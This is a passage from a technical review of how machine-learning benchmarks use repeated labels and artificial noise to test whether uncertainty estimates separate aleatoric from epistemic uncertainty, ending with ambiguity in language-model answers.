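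*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods with labels from real people. Nine or ten workers labelled 3,000 texts from each of three collections. Their average accuracy was 74 per cent for news articles, 79 per cent for consumer complaints and 56 per cent for film plots. The two methods that collected several labels per text tended to do better than the two that looked for the best annotator. However, no method was best on all three collections, and for news articles neither relabelling method was significantly better than choosing texts and annotators at random. All ten workers mislabelled 89 of the news articles, and more labels from the same workers would not have corrected those errors.

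Earlier studies of training also disagree. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites one in which several labels per example worked better than more examples for decision trees with very noisy labels, and another in which more examples worked better for language models with realistic noise. Relabelling is therefore hard to recommend for training in general. The case for it is strongest when labels are very noisy, mistakes are detectable, or new examples are scarce.

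Dorner and Hardt have a clearer result for testing. They prove that, when finding the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers with a fixed and large enough number of noisy labels, it is better to collect one label on each of many examples than to take a majority vote on each of fewer examples. Suppose each label is right 70 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three is right 78.4 per cent of the time, which makes the expected difference between the classifiers' measured accuracies 1.42 times as large. But using a third as many examples makes the random error about √3, or 1.73, times as large, so the difference is harder to detect. The result can fail if unlabelled examples are expensive or if the labelling errors favour the worse classifier.

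The opposite advice, to collect more labels per item, applies when the aim is to predict how people disagree. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated human responses based on five real datasets, including judgements of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. They compared a model that matched the human distribution with one that did not, and looked for the smallest total number of labels needed to tell the two apart reliably. On every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for at least one performance measure, almost always with more than ten labels per item. Measures that compare whole distributions worked better with more labels per item. For agreement with the majority vote, Korn and Welty (2026) report in *Building better AI benchmarks* that more items are generally better.

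One reason to collect more labels per item is that some measures add up the absolute gaps between predicted and observed label frequencies. With three labels per item, an observed frequency is typically off by up to 0.29, so the average gap is positive even for perfect predictions, and using more items does not remove this bias. With thirty labels per item, the typical error is at most 0.09. If the measure uses squared gaps instead, subtracting s²/n from each squared gap removes the bias with as few as two labels per item, where s² is the sample variance of the item's labels and n is the number of labels.

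## How well current methods separate the two

Repeated targets can also be used to test a model's uncertainty estimates. At each input, the sample variance s² estimates the noise variance, and (ȳ − f)² − s²/n estimates the model's squared error. Neither depends on the uncertainties that the model reports, so both can serve as references. Many published tests lack at least one of them.

### What a fair test needs

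Suppose four inputs have the following true values.

| Input | Noise variance | Squared error of the predicted mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A method that reports total uncertainty as both its aleatoric and its epistemic estimate does not separate the two. Its estimates still have a correlation of 0.71 with both the noise variance and the squared error of the mean. They also match the expected squared error of a new target perfectly, so a high correlation with total error is not evidence of separation.

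de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, call this the "total uncertainty trap". They require each estimate to follow its own kind of uncertainty, which they call consistency, and not to follow the other kind when the two are unrelated, which they call orthogonality. Between A and B, for example, the noise is the same, so a good aleatoric estimate would not change, but the total rises from 2 to 5.

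However, a correlation between the two estimates does not prove that a method has failed. If a dataset contained only inputs like A and D, even perfect estimates would rise and fall together. This can happen in real data when noisy inputs are also rare.

Correlations also don't measure whether the estimates are the right size. An epistemic estimate that is always a quarter of the true squared error correlates perfectly with it. A fair test should therefore check that the estimates match their reference values in size as well as in order.

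### Why detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough

Many studies test epistemic estimates by checking whether they are higher for inputs unlike the training data. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, show that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be a misleading test of epistemic estimates. They trained 17 methods on data about white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red wines. Several methods scored about 0.98, but so did a simple measure of distance from the training inputs. That measure doesn't use the targets, so it can't show how well a model knows the target distribution.

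The researchers then compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data. An ensemble now scored highest, at 0.67. The two methods with the most accurate epistemic estimates in the study's main benchmark scored 0.53 and 0.55. The ranking of methods depended on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers chose. Detection tests also provide little information about errors at familiar inputs.

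### A benchmark with several labels per image

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh published the first large benchmark of separation in 2024, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 methods, including ensembles, dropout, evidential networks and Laplace approximations, and tested all 19 on CIFAR-10 and 18 of them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Several people had labelled each test image, and the researchers used the entropy of those labels, which measures disagreement, as their reference for aleatoric uncertainty. They had no direct reference for epistemic uncertainty, so they tested whether the epistemic estimates were higher for artificially corrupted images. This substitute is also flawed because a corruption such as blur can make an image ambiguous even to people, which adds aleatoric uncertainty.

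Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over possible class probabilities. The standard way to split the uncertainty in this distribution is to measure the aleatoric part as the average entropy of the possible predictions. The epistemic part, called mutual information, is the entropy of the average prediction minus that average entropy. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, so images with a high aleatoric part usually had a high epistemic part too. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve.

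Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer training images in the regions where images are ambiguous. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this correlation at no more than 0.45, by correlating the annotators' disagreement with the models' epistemic estimates. The figure is rough because it relies on the same epistemic estimates that are being evaluated. But when the correlation is as high as 0.99, the two estimates provide almost the same information about an image.

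The comparison with the annotators is more direct. For almost all methods, the rank correlation with the annotators' disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. The highest possible correlation is unknown but below 1, because many images have tied reference values.

The exception was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. It was the best at detecting corrupted images, and its estimates were unrelated to the annotators' disagreement. Pairing it with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty gave two estimates with a correlation of only 0.15, and Mucsányi and colleagues consider this pairing promising. But the Mahalanobis method had been trained on corruptions of exactly the severity used in the test, and its advantage vanished at the next severity level. A low correlation also doesn't show that an estimate measures anything useful,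 since random numbers would be unrelated to the annotators' disagreement as well.

Results on small datasets may not carry over to large ones. On nine of the benchmark's thirteen tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 differed substantially from the ranking on ImageNet.

### Removing data and adding noise

Another approach is to change one kind of uncertainty and see which estimate changes. de Jong and colleagues trained classifiers on 1 to 100 per cent of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. They also randomly changed 0 to 100 per cent of the labels, which they expected to change only aleatoric uncertainty. In both experiments, they used the loss of accuracy as a proxy for the true uncertainty.

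The score averages four errors, two for each uncertainty estimate. One is how far the estimate's correlation with the accuracy loss falls short of 1 in the experiment where the estimate should respond. The other is how far that correlation is from 0 in the experiment where it should not, so a perfect method scores 0 overall.

The tests covered four kinds of network on two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and brain recordings. The entropy-based split averaged between 0.36 and 0.46, where lower is better. Kendall and Gal's learned variances for class scores did worse, at 0.51 to 0.73, mainly because label noise raised both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Nearly all the methods passed the consistency test for aleatoric uncertainty, but none reliably passed the orthogonality tests.

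On ImageNet, a deep ensemble's epistemic estimate tracked the accuracy lost to missing data and had a correlation of only 0.015 with the accuracy lost to label noise. But its aleatoric estimate had a correlation of magnitude 0.95 with the accuracy lost to missing data. Starting from a pretrained network made separation worse. For an ensemble pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10, the two correlations that should have been 0 (epistemic with label noise and aleatoric with missing data) were both above 0.9.

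One reason for these failures is that uncertainty about a category has a maximum. For a yes-or-no label, the total variance cannot exceed 0.25. If a network estimates a noise variance of 0.24, its epistemic variance can be at most 0.01, however little data it was trained on. The score also exaggerates some failures because it does not account for how much an estimate changes. An aleatoric estimate that rose only from 0.200 to 0.201 as data accumulated, perfectly correlated with accuracy, would count as a complete failure of orthogonality.

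Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, measured the size of the change instead. They randomly replaced between 10 and 50 per cent of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They divided the percentage change in the average epistemic estimate by that in the average aleatoric estimate. A ratio of 0.02 means when the aleatoric estimate doubles, the epistemic estimate changes by 2 per cent.

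The table shows the absolute value of this ratio, with mutual information as the epistemic estimate. Low-rank and full-rank models both approximate the posterior over the weights, but the low-rank version restricts how the weights can vary. The last three columns are for classifiers that used fixed features from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Labels replaced | Fashion-MNIST, from scratch, low-rank | CIFAR-10, from scratch, low-rank | CIFAR-10, fixed features, low-rank | CIFAR-10, fixed features, full-rank | CIFAR-10, fixed features, dropout |
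|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.040 | 1.830 | 0.325 | 0.728 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.344 | 0.145 | 0.519 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.077 | 0.377 |
| 40% | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.832 | 0.048 | 0.282 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.737 | 0.026 | 0.190 |

When the model was trained from scratch, the epistemic estimate barely responded to label noise. With fixed features and a low-rank posterior, it rose from 0.0045 to 0.047 when half the labels were replaced. The ratio of 0.737 implies that the aleatoric estimate rose to about 14 times its original value.

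Toure and Stephens conclude that fixed features cause the problem. But the comparison also changed the network's architecture, and the full-rank model separated the two estimates well at high noise levels with the same kind of fixed features, so the choice of posterior seems to matter too. Toure and Stephens also propose another epistemic estimate, which sums the variance of each class probability divided by twice its mean. It had a lower ratio than mutual information in nine of the ten comparisons from scratch, but all of those ratios were already below 0.05.

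Noisier targets make the mean harder to learn, so a ratio of zero is not necessarily the right goal. In the earlier Gaussian example with a prior variance of 1 and four targets, raising the noise variance from 4 to 16 raises the exact epistemic variance from 0.5 to 0.8. The noise variance rises by 300 per cent and the epistemic variance by 60 per cent, which gives a ratio of 0.2. With 36 targets, the ratio is 0.69. An exact posterior would therefore fail this test, and de Jong and colleagues' noise experiment has the same flaw.

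The near-zero ratios in the table could even mean that the models' error rose and their epistemic estimates failed to reflect it. Because the noise is artificial, this could be checked by measuring the actual error at each noise level. When half the labels are replaced at random, an image with an unambiguous label keeps that label with probability 0.55 and gets each of the other nine with probability 0.05. Comparing the predicted probabilities with these values would give the model's squared error.

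### Known references for both kinds

The main benchmark of Wizgall and colleagues has a reference for each kind of uncertainty. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the targets by drawing a random function and adding noise of known variance. They used three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two patterns of missing data, making 312 tasks.

They knew how the functions had been drawn, so they could work out which ones remained plausible given the training data. Their epistemic reference is the squared gap between the model's prediction and the mean under each plausible function, averaged over those functions. This equals the variance of the plausible means plus the squared distance from their average to the prediction. If the plausible means average 3 with a variance of 0.5 and the model predicts 4, the reference is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The second term includes errors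 that a whole ensemble may share.

The 17 methods ranked inputs by aleatoric uncertainty fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.86. The correlations for epistemic uncertainty were between 0.16 and 0.69. Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best on both. One of them was a version of SNGP, the network used in the best pair model. An evidential network and a neural-network version of DEUP did worst overall.

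For every method, the epistemic estimate followed the variance of the plausible means more closely than it followed the full reference. This supports the objection that current methods neglect bias, and here the researchers could measure that bias instead of inferring it.

The benchmark also shows why one should not judge separation by the correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The true aleatoric variance and the variance of the plausible means had an average rank correlation of 0.42. A deep ensemble's two estimates were less correlated (0.36) than those of the two best methods (0.46 and 0.51), but they were also less accurate. One evidential method based on decision trees had a correlation of 1.00, so its two estimates ranked the inputs in almost the same order.

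The ranking of methods was similar across datasets and families of functions, although methods did somewhat better when the functions matched their assumptions. The benchmark compares only the order of the estimates, so a method whose estimates were always ten times too small would not score any worse for it. It also covers only regression with artificial targets. Wizgall and colleagues describe a separate 2026 benchmark by Paplhám and colleagues that estimates both references from many human labels per input.

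### Calibrating the split with single labels

*JUCAL* is meant to correct both kinds of uncertainty in a trained ensemble. It divides every network's class scores by a constant, c₁, which makes each network more or less confident. It then multiplies each network's distance from the ensemble's average score by another constant, c₂, which changes how much the networks disagree. The same two constants apply to every input. It uses the pair that maximizes the likelihood of held-out labels, with one label per input.

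The standard alternative adjusts only the ensemble's average prediction, so, unlike *JUCAL*, it cannot make the ensemble more confident where the networks agree and less confident where they disagree. In tests on six text-classification tasks, each with the full data and with a tenth of it, *JUCAL* reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15 per cent compared with the best existing calibration methods. On most datasets, an ensemble of five networks calibrated with *JUCAL* did better than an ensemble of fifty with standard calibration, using about a tenth of the computation per prediction.

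However, better predictions do not show that the split is right. Suppose two networks give a label probabilities of 10 and 90 per cent. The aleatoric variance is then 0.09 and the epistemic variance is 0.16. Setting c₂ to zero would make both networks predict 50 per cent, so the aleatoric variance would be 0.25 and the epistemic variance zero. The average prediction is 50 per cent in both cases, so a single label at this input cannot distinguish them. Other inputs help determine c₂, but only through the networks' average predictions at those inputs.

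The study checked the split by comparing models trained on the full data with models trained on a tenth of it. With fifty networks, the epistemic estimate was substantially lower on all six tasks when the models had the full data. With five networks, it was lower on five of the six. These results and the mixed changes in the aleatoric estimate described earlier would be expected from a good split, but the test had no reference values for checking the size of either estimate.

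Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes epistemic calibration, a criterion for yes-or-no labels. Ordinary calibration groups inputs by the average prediction, whereas epistemic calibration groups them by an ensemble's full set of predictions. In each group, the share of positive labels must equal the average prediction.

Checking calibration separately on inputs where an ensemble's networks agree and where they disagree can reveal mistakes that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose the ensemble's average prediction is 70 per cent for every input, and the networks agree on half of the inputs and disagree on the other half. If 80 per cent of labels are positive where they agree and 60 per cent where they disagree, the ensemble is calibrated overall but miscalibrated within each group.

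The error measure compares the reported epistemic variance with the average squared distance between the networks' predictions and the observed share of positive labels. Let r be that share in a group, h a network's prediction, m the average prediction and V the variance of the predictions. Then

average of (r − h)² = (r − m)² + V

Subtracting V cancels the reported variance and leaves only (r − m)². In the group of coins where half have a heads probability of 0.8 and half 0.2, the correct epistemic variance is 0.09. An ensemble whose networks all predict 0.5 reports a variance of zero, and one whose networks are split evenly between predicting 0 and 1 reports 0.25. Both have an error of zero because their average prediction is right. Second-order calibration would detect both mistakes, but it requires pairs of labels.

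Epistemic calibration needs many inputs but only one label for each. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of networks, so Hoarau uses clusters of similar predictions instead. In an artificial example with 10,000 test inputs, about 200 clusters gave a good estimate of the error.

On CIFAR-10, recast as ten yes-or-no problems, dropout and its variant DropConnect, which switches off connections instead of units, had the lowest errors. Among the methods suited to the criterion, random forests had the highest error, followed by Bayesian logistic regression. Because the reported variance cancels, the ranking mainly reflects how well the average predictions are calibrated. That would explain how fixed-rate dropout can do so well even though its spread need not shrink with more data.

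### What each test can detect

The table compares these tests with the earlier test of pair models on CIFAR-10H.

| Test | Type of target | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mucsányi and colleagues | Repeated human labels for aleatoric uncertainty; corrupted images for epistemic | Aleatoric estimates that do not follow human disagreement | Wrong epistemic estimates on ordinary images |
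| de Jong and colleagues | Artificial label noise and reduced training data | An estimate that responds to the wrong change | Estimates of the wrong size |
| Toure and Stephens | Artificial label noise | How strongly noise affects the epistemic estimate | Whether that effect is correct |
| Wizgall and colleagues | Artificial targets with known noise | Wrong ranking of inputs by either kind, including neglected bias | Estimates of the wrong size |
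| *JUCAL* | Single labels, with two sizes of training set | An epistemic estimate that does not fall with more data | A wrong split at any one size |
| Hoarau | Single labels | Wrong average predictions within groups | A wrong epistemic variance when the average is right |
| Pair models on CIFAR-10H | At least 50 human labels per image | Epistemic variances of the wrong average size | Differences between images with the same predicted variance |

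Only the first and last tests use repeated targets, and only the last uses them to measure the model's error. Artificial targets let researchers know the truth exactly and vary the noise at will, but a method may do well on them because its assumptions happen to match how the targets were made. Repeated labels avoid that problem, but they measure only the noise in people's answers.

### Language models

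Language models are harder to test because a question can have several valid answers, each of which can be worded in many ways. A sound aleatoric reference would be the known frequency of each meaning among the valid answers, and the model's error would be the distance between those frequencies and the model's own. The experiment with the digits of π had such a reference because the researchers drew the answers from a known distribution, but it used a small model and a very narrow task.

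Recent work on ambiguous questions mostly aims for less than a full separation of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which concerns medical questions, cites earlier evidence that common measures of a language model's total uncertainty become much less reliable when a question is ambiguous. Many methods try to isolate the ambiguity by rewording or clarifying the question in several ways and measuring how much the model's answers change.

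*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that variation in answers can overstate or understate a question's ambiguity. Two rewordings with the same meaning may get different answers, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Two different meanings may also have the same answer, which hides the ambiguity. For example, "Who won the championship in 2024?" could refer to the men's or the women's competition, but if one club won both, the answers would not vary. The paper proposes estimating ambiguity from the possible interpretations without generating answers, and reports that this method detects ambiguous questions better while producing far less text.

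A method could identify every ambiguous question and still be wrong about how often each answer is correct. If one answer to a question is correct 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the noise variance is 0.09, while for an even split it is 0.25. A test that only labels questions as ambiguous or clear does not distinguish these two cases.
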